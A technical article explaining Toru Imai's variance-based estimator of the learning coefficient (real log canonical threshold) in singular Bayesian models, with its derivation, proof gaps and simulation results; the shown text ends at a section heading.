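# Toru Imai's estimator of real log canonical thresholds from posterior samples

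## The learning coefficient and how it was estimated before 2019

The learning coefficient, or real log canonical threshold (λ), measures the effective complexity of a Bayesian statistical model. In textbook models it equals half the number of parameters. In mixtures, neural networks and other models with redundant parameters, it is usually smaller, and its exact value is often unknown. In *Estimating Real Log Canonical Thresholds* (2019), Toru Imai of Kyoto University proposed estimating λ from the variance of the log-likelihood over random draws from a flattened posterior distribution. The paper seems to have remained a preprint, since Takio and Suzuki (2025) still cite it as one in *Estimation of the Learning Coefficient Using Empirical Loss*. Imai's formula builds on an earlier estimator by Sumio Watanabe, who founded the theory in which λ appears, and is hard to understand without it.

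### Regular and singular models

A statistical model is a family of distributions p(x|w) indexed by a d-dimensional parameter vector w. It is regular if different parameters always give different distributions and its Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the distribution is to small changes in w, is positive definite everywhere. Any other model is singular. Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, lists neural networks, normal mixtures, reduced-rank regression and hidden Markov models among singular models, and adds that a model with layers or hidden variables is singular in general.

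A small example is the mixture of two normal distributions

α N(μ₁, 1) + (1 − α) N(μ₂, 1),

which has three parameters: the weight α and the two means. Suppose the data really come from N(0, 1). Then μ₁ = μ₂ = 0 gives the right distribution whatever α is. So does α = 1 with μ₁ = 0, whatever μ₂ is, and so does the mirror image of that case. A segment and two whole lines of parameters therefore describe the same distribution, and the data cannot tell them apart. Half the parameter count is 1.5, but λ = 3/4, a value that Drton and Plummer (2013), in *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models*, take from work by Miki Aoyagi. If the data come from a genuine mixture of two components, the same model has λ = 3/2. The coefficient thus depends on the true distribution as well as on the model (and, in some cases, on the prior).

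### Two definitions of λ

Let K(w) be the average log-likelihood per observation that one loses by using w in place of the best parameter, and let V(ε) be the volume of the parameters with K(w) < ε. As ε shrinks to zero,

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1),

where c is a constant and m, the multiplicity, is a positive integer. In most of the examples that follow m is 1 and the logarithm drops out. A small λ means that many parameters are nearly optimal. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, put this in terms of information: when m = 1, halving an already small tolerance ε costs about λ more bits to specify the acceptable parameters.

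With one parameter and the quadratic loss K(w) = w², the condition K < ε means |w| < ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2. The quartic loss K(w) = w⁴ is flatter near its minimum. The condition then means |w| < ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. When the loss is a sum of terms in separate parameters, the exponents add. A regular model has d quadratic directions, so λ = d/2.

The mixture's coefficient can be calculated the same way. Near μ₁ = μ₂ = 0, the loss is roughly quadratic in the overall mean αμ₁ + (1 − α)μ₂. Once that mean is right, a gap between μ₁ and μ₂ only widens the distribution, by an amount proportional to the gap squared, so the loss is quartic in the gap and flat in α. The coefficient is therefore 1/2 + 1/4 + 0 = 3/4.

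When K is a product rather than a sum, its flattest factor determines λ. For K = w₁²w₂⁴, an example from Lau and colleagues, that factor is w₂⁴ and λ = 1/4. For K = w₁²w₂², the two factors are equally flat and the volume shrinks like ε^(1/2) log(1/ε), so λ = 1/2 and m = 2.

Watanabe's theory also has an equivalent definition through the zeta function

ζ(z) = ∫ K(w)^z φ(w) dw,

where φ is the prior density and z a complex number. This function extends to the whole complex plane except for poles on the negative real axis. The largest pole is −λ, and its order is m. Takio and Suzuki work through the case of a normal distribution with unknown mean, where K(w) = w²/2 and the prior is uniform on [−1, 1]. The integral comes to 2^(−z)/(2z + 1), with a pole at −1/2. A quartic loss puts 4z + 1 in the denominator and moves the pole to −1/4. The two definitions agree because ζ(z) is the integral of ε^z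 against dV(ε), and near zero that is an integral of ε^(z+λ−1), which contributes 1/(z + λ).

Real models seldom have a loss this simple. Heisuke Hironaka's theorem on resolution of singularities guarantees that, in each patch, there are new coordinates u in which K is a product of even powers u_j^(2k_j), while the prior and the change of volume together contribute powers |u_j|^(h_j). Then λ is the smallest value of (h_j + 1)/(2k_j), and m is the largest number of coordinates in one patch that attain it. Watanabe's worked example is a neural network with three parameters and K = (ab + c)² + a²b⁴. In one patch, with c′ as the new third coordinate, the loss becomes a²b⁴(c′² + 1) and the volume factor becomes |ab²|. The coordinate a gives (1 + 1)/2 = 1 and b gives (2 + 1)/4 = 3/4. No patch gives a smaller value, so λ is again 3/4. Finding the coordinates is hard, and in *Singular Learning Theory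 for Factor Analysis*, Drton, Gross and colleagues (2025) call the computation infeasible at the scale of practical statistical problems.

### Why statisticians want the number

Bayesian model selection compares models by their marginal likelihood, the probability a model gives the data averaged over its prior. The free energy F is minus its logarithm. Write L_n(w) = −(1/n) Σ log p(X_i|w) for the average loss on n observations and w₀ for the best parameter. Watanabe's central result is

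F = nL_n(w₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + O_p(1),

where O_p(1) stands for a random remainder that stays bounded as n grows. With this sign a smaller F means a better model. (Imai works with the log-likelihood itself, which reverses the sign of F and of everything derived from it.) The λ log n term has a simple origin: only parameters with K below about 1/n contribute much to the marginal likelihood, and their volume is V(1/n), or n^(−λ)(log n)^(m−1) up to a constant.

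In a regular model λ = d/2 and m = 1, and the formula reduces to the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which statisticians have used since 1978. In a singular model BIC penalizes complexity too heavily. Drton and Plummer simulated the normal mixture at sample sizes from 50 to 100 and plotted twice the log marginal likelihood, relative to the likelihood of the truth, against log n. In theory the slope is −2λ. They found a slope of −2.98 on data from a genuine mixture, where theory gives −3, and −1.62 on N(0, 1) data, where theory gives −1.5. At n = 1,000, using λ = 1.5 in place of 0.75 understates the marginal likelihood by a factor of about 180.

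Statisticians cannot just put the right λ into BIC, because λ depends on the unknown truth. To choose the rank of a regression matrix, for instance, they would first have to know the true rank. Drton and Plummer's singular BIC addresses this by considering, for each candidate model i, every submodel j that might contain the truth. For each pair, it approximates the marginal likelihood by the maximum likelihood times (log n)^(m_ij − 1)/n^(λ_ij). It then averages over j, with weights found by solving a system of equations in the approximations. The user has to supply λ_ij and m_ij for every pair, or at least bounds on them. In their example of a regression with five responses and three covariates, the rank-3 model alone needs four coefficients: 9/2, 11/2, 13/2 and 15/2 for true ranks 0 to 3.

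This requirement motivated Imai, since in 2019 mathematicians had exact values for few models. They have since found more. Drton and colleagues found the coefficients for factor analysis, which explains p observed variables by k hidden factors. If the truth has r factors and is otherwise generic, λ = (p(k + 2) + r(p − k + 1))/4. With ten variables, two factors in the model and one in the truth, λ is 12.25, whereas BIC would use 14.5. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives an algorithm that finds λ exactly for any polynomial in two variables with rational coefficients. For neural networks, however, *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) still describes broadly applicable methods as limited. When no exact value is available, researchers still usually estimate λ from samples.

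### WBIC

Watanabe's route to an estimate begins with the tempered posterior, the distribution proportional to

φ(w) Π p(X_i|w)^β.

The power β is the inverse temperature. At β = 1 this is the ordinary posterior and at β = 0 it is the prior, so a small β lets the parameter wander further from the best fit. Let E_β stand for the mean over this distribution. The free energy equals the integral of E_β[nL_n(w)] over β from 0 to 1, which one can compute by sampling at many temperatures, at considerable cost. But E_β[nL_n(w)] falls steadily as β rises, so exactly one inverse temperature between 0 and 1 gives a mean equal to F. Watanabe proved that this optimal value approaches 1/log n. The widely applicable Bayesian information criterion, WBIC, is the mean at that temperature:

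WBIC = E_β[nL_n(w)], with β = 1/log n.

Computing WBIC requires a single run of Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a family of methods for drawing samples from a distribution, and does not require knowing λ. The older WAIC, from Watanabe's *Asymptotic Equivalence of Bayes Cross Validation and Widely Applicable Information Criterion* (2010), instead estimates the loss on new data.

For any β that shrinks in proportion to 1/log n, Watanabe showed that

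E_β[nL_n(w)] = nL_n(w₀) + λ/β + U_n √(λ/(2β)) + O_p(1).

The term λ/β follows from the volume law. If near-optimal parameters have volume ε^λ, then under the tempered posterior nK has approximately a gamma distribution with shape λ and mean λ/β. The next term is random through U_n, which has mean zero, approaches a normal distribution, and has variance below 1 when the model contains the truth. This term vanishes in regular models and in reduced-rank regression, but not in singular models generally. When it does not vanish, it can be large; for λ = 3/4 and n = 1,000, its standard deviation can be as high as 1.6, while λ log n is about 5.2.

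WBIC is also a biased approximation to the free energy. Friel, McKeone and colleagues (2016), in *Investigation of the widely applicable Bayesian information criterion*, found that it can systematically overestimate the marginal likelihood, especially in small samples. In a companion preprint, *On the overestimation of widely applicable Bayesian information criterion* (2019), Imai traced this to a constant-order term, the singular fluctuation. On the normal mixture with 50 observations, WBIC averaged 73.36, while direct Monte Carlo integration gave 74.32. An error of about one unit matters when comparing close models, but much of it should cancel in what follows.

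### Two temperatures

The expansion contains λ, but also nL_n(w₀), the loss at a best parameter that nobody knows. The maximum likelihood fit is a poor stand-in, since Watanabe notes that in singular models its loss falls much further below nL_n(w₀) than in regular ones. (Estimators for neural networks nonetheless subtract the loss at the trained weights.) Watanabe's solution was to take the mean at two inverse temperatures, β₁ and β₂, both of order 1/log n. The unknown loss is the same in both expansions, so it disappears on subtraction:

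E_β₁[nL_n(w)] − E_β₂[nL_n(w)] = λ(1/β₁ − 1/β₂) + O_p(√(log n)).

Dividing by 1/β₁ − 1/β₂, which is of order log n, gives the two-temperature estimator:

λ̂ = (E_β₁[nL_n(w)] − E_β₂[nL_n(w)]) / (1/β₁ − 1/β₂).

The estimator's error is of order 1/√(log n), so it converges to λ as n grows (it is consistent). This guarantee is weak, because 1/√(log n) falls only from 0.38 to 0.27 as n grows from a thousand to a million observations.

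Taken literally, the method needs two MCMC runs, one at each temperature. Watanabe avoided the second by reweighting the draws from the first:

E_β₂[nL_n(w)] = E_β₁[nL_n(w) e^(−(β₂−β₁)nL_n(w))] / E_β₁[e^(−(β₂−β₁)nL_n(w))].

The equation is an identity when the means are exact, although Imai calls the right-hand side an approximation. Error arises only because a run yields finitely many draws. When the temperatures are far apart, a few draws can account for most of the total weight.

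Watanabe tested the reweighted version on reduced-rank regression with six inputs, six outputs and a true rank of 3. The test used 100 data sets of 500 observations each, with β₁ = 1/log n and β₂ = 1.5/log n.

| Rank of the model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the parameter count | 6 | 12 | 18 | 24 | 30 | 36 |
| Exact λ | 5.5 | 10 | 13.5 | 15 | 16 | 17 |
| Mean estimate | 5.50 | 9.93 | 13.44 | 14.69 | 15.74 | 16.53 |
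| Standard deviation | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.88 |

The estimates follow λ closely, even where the parameter count overstates it by a factor of two. They are too low for ranks 4 to 6, where the model's rank exceeds the true rank. At rank 6 the shortfall is 0.47, about five standard errors of the mean, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Watanabe attributes the differences to lower-order terms, including the log log n term at ranks 4 and 6, where m = 2. The test is also favourable because U_n is zero in this model.

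The theory does not specify the gap between the temperatures, and Takio and Suzuki know of no established rule for choosing it. They fitted a two-component Poisson mixture to 750 observations from a single Poisson distribution, for which λ = 0.75, and held β₁ at 1/log n. With β₂ at 1.5/log n, the estimates had a mean of 0.777 and a variance of 0.053. With β₂ at 5/log n, the mean was 0.773 and the variance fell to 0.007. At 1,000/log n, the variance hardly improved and the mean rose to 0.808. A narrow gap makes the estimate noisy because the estimator divides a small difference between two noisy means by a small number, while a very wide gap puts β₂ outside the range where the expansion holds. Imai removed the need to choose a gap by letting it shrink to zero, so that the difference quotient becomes a derivative, which can be written as a variance.

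## How the variance estimator works and what has been proved

### From a difference to a variance

Write ℓ(w) = Σ log p(X_i|w) for the total log-likelihood, which is the same as −nL_n(w), and take the logarithm of the constant that normalizes the tempered posterior:

A(β) = log ∫ φ(w) e^(βℓ(w)) dw.

Differentiating in β brings down a factor ℓ(w) inside the integral, so the first derivative is a posterior mean. A second differentiation gives the mean of the square minus the square of the mean:

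A′(β) = E_β[ℓ(w)] and A″(β) = Var_β[ℓ(w)].

Both identities hold for any β at which the integrals are finite, and neither was new in 2019. In the WBIC paper, Watanabe used only the sign of the second identity, to show that the mean loss falls as β rises, while Imai used its size.

Place the two inverse temperatures of Watanabe's estimator at β and β + Δ. Since 1/β − 1/(β + Δ) equals Δ/(β(β + Δ)), the estimator becomes

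β(β + Δ) × (E_(β+Δ)[ℓ(w)] − E_β[ℓ(w)]) / Δ.

As Δ shrinks to zero, the factor in front tends to β² and the quotient tends to A″(β). The result is the variance estimator:

λ̂ = β² Var_β[ℓ(w)], with β = c/log n.

Here c is a positive constant, which Imai recommends setting to 1. Researchers working on neural networks usually start from the average loss L_n and write t for nβ. In this notation, the estimator is t² times the variance of L_n. Cai (2026) points out in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* that the two forms are exactly equivalent.

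### Why the variance contains λ

When m = 1 and we ignore noise in the data, the excess loss of a parameter, nK(w), approximately follows the Gamma distribution mentioned earlier, with shape λ and mean λ/β. The volume law makes the prior density of an excess loss x proportional to x^(λ−1), and tempering multiplies this density by e^(−βx). The product is proportional to the density of a Gamma distribution with shape λ and rate β, which has variance λ/β².

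Estimating λ from the mean requires subtracting the unknown baseline nL_n(w₀). Adding a constant to every loss leaves the variance unchanged, so λ can be estimated from the variance without knowing the baseline.

Suppose the model is a normal distribution with unknown mean w, known variance 1 and a flat prior on the whole line, and n = 1,000, so β = 1/log n = 0.145. The tempered posterior is then normal, centred on the sample mean x̄, with variance 1/(nβ). The log-likelihood is below its maximum by n(w − x̄)²/2, which is 1/(2β) times the square of a standard normal variable. The variance of the log-likelihood is therefore 1/(2β²), or 23.9, and multiplying by β² gives 0.5, the correct λ. This variance does not depend on x̄, so in this model the estimate is exact for every data set. For the quartic loss K(w) = w⁴, again without noise, the variance is 11.9 and the estimate is 0.25.

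The variance estimator doesn't need the baseline, but a variance is harder to estimate than a mean from a finite number of draws, especially when the distribution is as skewed as a Gamma with small λ. With S independent draws, the relative standard error of the sample variance is about √((2 + 6/λ)/S). For λ = 3/4 and 1,000 draws, this is 10%, whereas the mean excess loss would have a relative error of 3.7% if the baseline were known. MCMC draws are correlated, so S here means the effective number of draws, which can be far below the nominal number.

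### Computing the estimate

The procedure has five steps.

1. Simulate n observations from the distribution one wants to treat as the truth. (With real data, the result estimates λ for whatever distribution produced them.)
2. Set β = 1/log n and run MCMC on the tempered posterior.
3. For each retained draw of w, add up the log-likelihood over all n observations.
4. Take the variance of these totals across draws and multiply it by β².
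5. Repeat the whole procedure on R independently simulated data sets and average the results.

The R runs are independent, so a user with enough processors can finish them all in the time one takes. To estimate the coefficient λ_ij for the singular BIC, one simulates data from submodel j and fits model i to them. Step 3 requires the full data set. When researchers evaluate a neural network's loss on small random batches instead, the batch noise inflates the variance.

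### What the theorems assume

Imai takes over four conditions from Watanabe's theory.

- The parameter set is closed and bounded, and analytic functions (functions that equal their own power series near each point) describe its boundary.
- The prior density is a non-negative analytic function times a smooth positive one. It may touch zero, but not too flatly. Watanabe (2007), in *Equations of States in Singular Statistical Estimation*, gives exp(−1/‖w‖²) as a factor that could upset the theory if the true parameter lies at the origin.
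- The log-likelihood ratio log(q(x)/p(x|w)), where q is the true density, is analytic in w and has a finite sixth moment.
- Near the best parameters, the mean square of this ratio is at most a constant times its mean. This is the condition of relatively finite variance.

Relatively finite variance limits the noise from the data, so that the log-likelihood of a parameter that is almost optimal on average cannot fluctuate widely. The condition holds whenever the model is regular or contains the truth. It can fail when a singular model does not contain the truth, and the free energy then behaves differently for large n (Watanabe, 2024, *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics*). Imai states the condition in terms of q, whereas the WBIC paper uses the best approximation to q within the model. The two versions agree only if the model contains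 the truth. The difference does not matter for data simulated from a submodel, but for real data the WBIC paper's version is the relevant one, and nobody can verify it without knowing q.

The other conditions can also fail. The log-likelihood ratio of a mixture a p₁(x) + (1 − a) p₂(x) is not analytic at a = 0, though Watanabe restores analyticity by writing the two weights as squares. Imai's simulations use normal priors on the means of a mixture, which leave the parameter set unbounded. Normal tails are light enough that this probably causes no problem, but the theorem does not strictly cover the case.

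### Consistency and its rate

Under these conditions, Imai's first proposition is that the variance estimator is consistent, with an error of order 1/√(log n). This is the same order as for two temperatures. Differentiating Watanabe's expansion of E_β[nL_n(w)] also gives the leading error explicitly:

λ̂ = λ + (U_n/2) √(λβ/2) + smaller terms.

For λ = 3/4, the standard deviation of the error term is at most 0.12 at n = 1,000, and the bound is still 0.08 at n = 1,000,000. Averaging over data sets is a much more efficient way to reduce the standard deviation than increasing n, since R = 100 data sets divide it by ten.

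Imai's second proposition is that the average over R data sets, λ̂_R, is asymptotically normal. As printed, it has λ̂_R − λ converging to a normal distribution whose variance contains 1/log n. That variance goes to zero as n grows, so the statement has no fixed limit. With the proper scaling it reads

√(log n) (λ̂_R − λ) → N(0, cv/(4R)),

for fixed R, where v is the limiting variance of U_n√(λ/2) and is below λ/2 if the model contains the truth. Where U_n is zero, as in regular models, the normal distribution collapses to a point, and all one learns is that the error shrinks faster than 1/√(log n). Averaging over data sets also does nothing about a bias they all share.

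### Gaps in the proofs

Imai obtains the first proposition by differentiating Watanabe's expansion term by term in β. But Watanabe proved only that the remainder in this expansion is bounded, and a bounded function can have a very large derivative. For example, sin(nβ) stays between −1 and 1, but its derivative in β can be as large as n. Multiplied by β², with β = 1/log n, this becomes n/(log n)², which grows without limit as n increases. Imai's proof does not rule out a remainder of this kind.

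Takio and Suzuki rederive the estimator by letting two temperatures converge, and they face the same difficulty. Their starting error bound applies when β₁ log n and β₂ log n are different fixed constants. As the constants approach each other, the estimator divides its remainder by an ever smaller number, and the bound no longer applies.

The order of Imai's new remainder also looks wrong. Imai gives it as smaller than (log n)^(−3/2), which means it would vanish even before being multiplied by β². But when m is 2 or more, the multiplicity alone adds a term to the variance that grows roughly like log n. The next line of the proof needs only a remainder smaller than (log n)^(3/2), so the minus sign in the exponent is probably a slip.

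The consistency result still holds, because it can be proved without differentiation. Let nK_n(w) = nL_n(w) − nL_n(w₀) be the excess loss on the actual data. In his proof of the expansion, Watanabe integrates nK_n(w) over the tempered posterior and gets Γ(λ + 1)/(βΓ(λ)) = λ/β to leading order. The same calculation for the square of nK_n(w) gives Γ(λ + 2)/(β²Γ(λ)) = λ(λ + 1)/β². Subtracting the squared mean leaves a variance of λ/β², as in the Gamma picture. The relative errors of the two integrals are of order √β and 1/log(nβ), which are small enough to recover Imai's rate as well.

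### The choice of temperature

Imai's case for c = 1 is weaker. Imai starts from an inverse temperature at which the mean loss is exactly nL_n(w₀) + λ/β, with no noise term, and treats the estimator as unbiased there. Imai then takes the value 1/log n from Watanabe's theorem on the optimal temperature for WBIC, but that theorem concerns a different temperature, the one at which the mean loss equals the free energy.

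Imai's own condition also does not determine whether the variance estimator is correct. In the normal-mean example, the mean loss is nL_n(x̄) + 1/(2β), which differs from nL_n(w₀) + λ/β at every temperature unless x̄ equals the true mean. The variance estimator is still exact at every temperature.

In the same passage, Imai argues that no pair of temperatures can make the two-temperature estimator unbiased, but the argument has a sign error. It uses +λ/β in the expansion for the log-likelihood, where the correct term is −λ/β, as Imai writes earlier in the paper. With the correct sign, the key inequality no longer follows. The normal mean is again a counterexample, since any two temperatures give exactly 1/2.

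Any fixed c gives a consistent estimator, and the theory does not determine which value is best. A smaller c reduces the random error but increases the influence of the prior and the multiplicity. Setting c = 1 is a sensible convention, and the same MCMC run then also yields WBIC.

### The effect of multiplicity

The volume law has a logarithmic factor when m exceeds 1, and so does the normalizing constant. Leaving aside the baseline and the noise, that constant is approximately

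C (nβ)^(−λ) (log nβ)^(m−1).

Taking the logarithm, differentiating twice and multiplying by β² gives

λ̂ ≈ λ − (m − 1)/log(nβ) − (m − 1)/(log(nβ))².

The estimate is therefore too low by about (m − 1)/log(nβ). For m = 2, the shortfall is 0.20 at n = 1,000, 0.14 at n = 10,000 and 0.09 at n = 1,000,000. A larger R does not reduce it, because every data set has the same shortfall.

These figures are only a guide, since the width of the prior also matters. Cai solves one case exactly: the loss u²v², for which λ = 1/2 and m = 2, with a normal prior of standard deviation h centred on the singular point. The variance estimator then has the value

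1/2 − 1/A − 1/A² + smaller terms, where A = log(16nβh⁴) − 0.577.

With h = 1 and n = 1,000 this comes to 0.34, while the rough rule gives 0.30. With h = 2 and nβ = 10,000 it comes to 0.42, while the rough rule gives 0.39. An estimator based on the mean loss has the 1/A term but not the 1/A² term, so it does slightly better (0.36 in the first case). If m were known, one could add the correction back, but m is seldom known when λ is unknown. Imai leaves the estimation of m to future work.

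### The variance at β = 1

Statisticians were already computing a variance of this kind from ordinary posteriors. In 2004 Andrew Gelman and co-authors proposed 2 Var₁[ℓ(w)], twice the variance at β = 1, as an effective number of parameters. Half of it is Imai's formula with β = 1 in place of 1/log n. In a regular model that contains the truth it averages d/2 for large n, as it should. In singular models it generally has a bias, which involves a second quantity from Watanabe's theory, the singular fluctuation:

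ν(β) = lim (β/2) E[Σ Var_β[log p(X_i|w)]],

where the limit is for large n and E is the average over data sets. Watanabe's equations of state imply that the average excess loss on the training data tends to λ/β − ν(β). The variance is minus the derivative of the mean loss, so its average tends to λ/β² + ν′(β). At β = 1 this is λ + ν′(1), the limit given in *Asymptotic Equivalence of Bayes Cross Validation and Widely Applicable Information Criterion*. In regular models that contain the truth, ν equals d/2 at every temperature and the derivative vanishes. In singular models ν usually changes with β, and no amount of data removes the bias.

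Multiplying through by β² gives λ + β²ν′(β), and the second term goes to zero as the temperature parameter β does. The random error also shrinks, whereas at β = 1 the variance in a singular model generally keeps fluctuating from one data set to the next, however large n is.

### Two variances and the "heat capacity"

The sum inside ν(β) is the one WAIC uses as its penalty. It is easy to confuse with the variance in Imai's formula. WAIC takes the variance of each observation's log-likelihood and adds them up, while Imai adds up the log-likelihoods first and then takes the variance. The difference consists of all the covariances between observations:

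Var_β[Σ log p(X_i|w)] = Σ Var_β[log p(X_i|w)] + Σ_(i≠j) Cov_β[log p(X_i|w), log p(X_j|w)].

The covariances are substantial. In the normal-mean example at β = 1, the sum of variances is about 1 and the variance of the sum is 1/2. Increasing w slightly improves the fit to observations above the sample mean and worsens it for those below. These changes cancel in the total, but each still adds to the sum of variances. At n = 1,000 and β = 0.145, the variance of the sum is larger, at 23.9 compared with 6.9 for the sum of variances. Using WAIC's sum in Imai's formula would give 0.145 instead of 0.5, and the result would approach zero as n grew.

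In physics, the heat capacity of a system with energy H is β² times the variance of H, in units where Boltzmann's constant is 1. Watanabe's 2024 review identifies the energy of a statistical model with its total negative log-likelihood. With this energy, Imai's estimator equals the heat capacity at β = 1/log n, and the value of 1/2 for the normal mean is an instance of the equipartition rule, by which each quadratic degree of freedom contributes 1/2 to the heat capacity.

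*On the correspondence between thermodynamics and inference* (2017) made this connection before Imai. It defines a "learning capacity" by analogy with heat capacity, differentiating with respect to the sample size instead of β. For large samples, the learning capacity equals half the number of parameters in a regular model and half an effective number of parameters in a singular one, which amounts to λ. *Thermodynamic Response Functions in Singular Bayesian Models* (2026) also calls the variance of the summed log-likelihood a heat capacity, but without the factor β².

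Sean Plummer (not the co-author of the singular BIC) instead identifies the heat capacity with the singular fluctuation ν in *Singular Fluctuation as Specific Heat in Bayesian Learning* (2026). The proof sets the sum of the separate variances equal to the variance of the sum, which drops the covariances. For the normal mean, this would make ν equal to 1/4, but Plummer also states, correctly, that ν tends to d/2 in regular models, which is 1/2 here. The singular fluctuation enters the heat capacity only through its derivative, in the term β²ν′(β).

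## How accurate the estimator is in simulations

Imai tested the variance estimator on normal mixtures, reduced-rank regression and binomial mixtures, and then used the estimates to select models. Takio and Suzuki later compared Imai's estimator with their own.

### Normal mixtures

The first test uses the two-component normal mixture with data from N(0, 1), for which λ = 0.75. Imai simulated 1,000 data sets at each of five sample sizes and sampled from the tempered posteriors with Stan, an MCMC program. For comparison, Imai also computed the two-temperature estimator with β₁ = 1/log n and three choices of β₂, using a separate MCMC run at each temperature. The mean squared errors below are the squared bias plus the variance, calculated from Imai's means and standard deviations.

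| Estimator | MCMC runs | Mean, n = 50 | Mean, n = 1,000 | Standard deviation, n = 1,000 | Mean squared error, n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | 1 | 0.835 | 0.764 | 0.139 | 0.0195 |
| Two-temperature, β₂ = 1.1/log n | 2 | 0.841 | 0.798 | 0.887 | 0.7891 |
| Two-temperature, β₂ = 2/log n | 2 | 0.863 | 0.777 | 0.137 | 0.0195 |
| Two-temperature, β₂ = 11/log n | 2 | 0.877 | 0.778 | 0.088 | 0.0085 |
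| Variance at β = 1 | 1 | 0.866 | 0.786 | 0.272 | 0.0753 |
| Variance, average of 100 data sets | 100 | 0.835 | 0.763 | 0.013 | 0.0003 |

Imai's variance estimator has the smallest bias at every sample size. At n = 1,000, however, the two-temperature estimator with the widest gap has less than half its mean squared error, because it varies less from one data set to the next. At n = 50 and n = 100, their mean squared errors are about equal. Averaging over data sets reduces the variation but not the bias, so over 100 data sets Imai's estimator would have an error of about 0.0003, against 0.0009 for the two-temperature estimator. Imai designed the estimator to be averaged in this way, so its low bias is an advantage, but someone with a single data set would do better with two well-separated temperatures.

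In theory, the leading error term of the variance estimates should shrink by a quarter between n = 50 and n = 1,000, but their standard deviation barely changes, from 0.138 to 0.139. The standard deviation at n = 1,000 also exceeds the theoretical maximum for that term, 0.117. MCMC noise could account for the excess, because it does not shrink as n grows. With about 1,000 effective draws per run, it would add an error of 0.075, enough to raise 0.117 to 0.139. Imai does not state how many draws the runs had.

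At β = 1 the standard deviation rises from 0.205 to 0.272. This fits the theory that, in a singular model, the variance at that temperature does not converge to a constant as n grows.

Imai also reports results for Watanabe's one-run version, which reweights the draws from β₁ instead of sampling again at β₂. The results look very poor. At n = 1,000 and β₂ = 1.1/log n, the mean is 1.43 and the standard deviation is 0.83. Imai suggests that the reweighting causes the bias, but a mistake in the calculation is more likely. When the gap is narrow, reweighting a set of draws gives almost exactly the variance estimate from those draws, so the mean should have been about 0.76 and the standard deviation about 0.14. At n = 50, the one-run means are 1.84, 1.33 and 1.06 times the two-run means for the three gaps. The ratios would be 1.83, 1.33 and 1.05 if Imai had reweighted the draws from β₂ instead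 of those from β₁, which would shift them one gap too far. These results are therefore poor evidence against the one-run method, which worked well in Watanabe's test. If calculated correctly, it might well match the two-run results with half the computation.

### Reduced-rank regression

The exact coefficient λ is known for every pair of model rank and true rank in reduced-rank regression. Imai averaged the estimates over 100 data sets for each pair, using sampling code from Watanabe's website. The sample size is 10,000 in the paper's text but 2,000 in the table's caption. The errors (estimate minus λ) were as follows.

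| Model rank | True rank 1 | True rank 2 | True rank 3 | True rank 4 | True rank 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | | | | |
| 2 | −0.09* | +0.01 | | | |
| 3 | −0.08 | −0.25* | −0.01 | | |
| 4 | −0.25* | −0.20 | −0.21* | +0.02 | |
| 5 | −0.18 | −0.35* | −0.19 | −0.21* | −0.15 |

The coefficients range from 5.5 to 17.5, so these errors are relatively small. The largest is −0.35, on a true value of 15. But all ten estimates for models with a higher rank than the truth are too low. Imai gives no standard deviations here, but those in Watanabe's test of the same model suggest standard errors of roughly 0.05, which are too small for chance to explain the pattern.

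Multiplicity may explain part of the shortfall, because m = 2 lowers the estimate by about 0.14 at n = 10,000, or 0.18 at n = 2,000. Miki Aoyagi and Watanabe derived a formula for the multiplicity, which Liu and Suzuki (2024) reprint in *Learning under Singularity*. Imai's values of λ fit six inputs and six outputs, in which case m is 2 when the ranks of the model and the truth add up to an odd number (starred in the table) and 1 otherwise. The six starred estimates are too low by 0.23 on average. The other four overfitted cases are too low by 0.16, although multiplicity should have no effect on them, so something else lowers the estimates too. Watanabe's two-temperature estimates were also too low when the model's rank exceeded the truth, so the cause probably isn't specific to the variance formula.

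### Binomial mixtures

For mixtures of binomial distributions, exact coefficients are mostly unavailable, so Imai compared the estimates with two upper bounds from Drton and Plummer. If the model has i components and the true distribution has j, the looser bound is (i + j − 1)/2 and the tighter one is (i + 3j − 2)/4. Imai again used 100 data sets, this time of 10,000 observations each, and each observation was a count out of 30.

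| Components in model, in truth | Half the parameter count | Looser bound | Tighter bound | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| 3, 1 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.29 |
| 4, 1 | 3.5 | 2 | 1.25 | 1.66 |
| 3, 2 | 2.5 | 2 | 1.75 | 1.84 |
| 4, 2 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 2 | 2.20 |

All five estimates exceed the tighter bound. If that bound applies, the estimates are too high by at least 0.29 for the three-component model and 0.41 for the four-component model when the true distribution has one component. When the model has one component too many, the tighter bound equals the true threshold, and the estimates are close to it.

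Whether the bound applies depends on the prior. Drton and Plummer assume a prior density that is bounded away from zero. Kurumadani's *Real Log Canonical Thresholds at Non-singular Points* (2024) derives the same bound by a different method, for priors that are positive at the true parameters. Imai's uniform prior on the mixture weights causes no difficulty. But for each success probability p, Imai used a uniform prior on log(p/(1 − p)) over the whole real line. The density of p is then proportional to 1/(p(1 − p)), which has an infinite integral, so the prior is improper.

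With two or more components, the improper prior used here gives an improper posterior, though not all improper priors do. If one component fits the data reasonably well, the likelihood stays above some positive value as another component's success probability goes to 0. The integral over that second probability is therefore infinite at any inverse temperature, so there is no tempered posterior to sample from. Friel and colleagues explicitly assume a proper prior when they use tempered posteriors. Imai's estimates must then depend on how far the sampler happened to move, and strictly speaking there is no λ to compare them with.

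Cutting the prior off at some extreme probability would make it proper, and the tighter bound would then hold. The estimates of 1.29 and 1.66 are too high under that bound, but the improper prior may be the cause. A surplus component with p near 0 predicts almost nothing but zeros, so the fit worsens in direct proportion to the component's weight. While the sampler is in that region, such a component adds about 1 to the apparent coefficient, compared with 1/4 under the tighter bound. A rerun with a proper prior would show whether the prior explains the high estimates.

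### Selecting models with estimated coefficients

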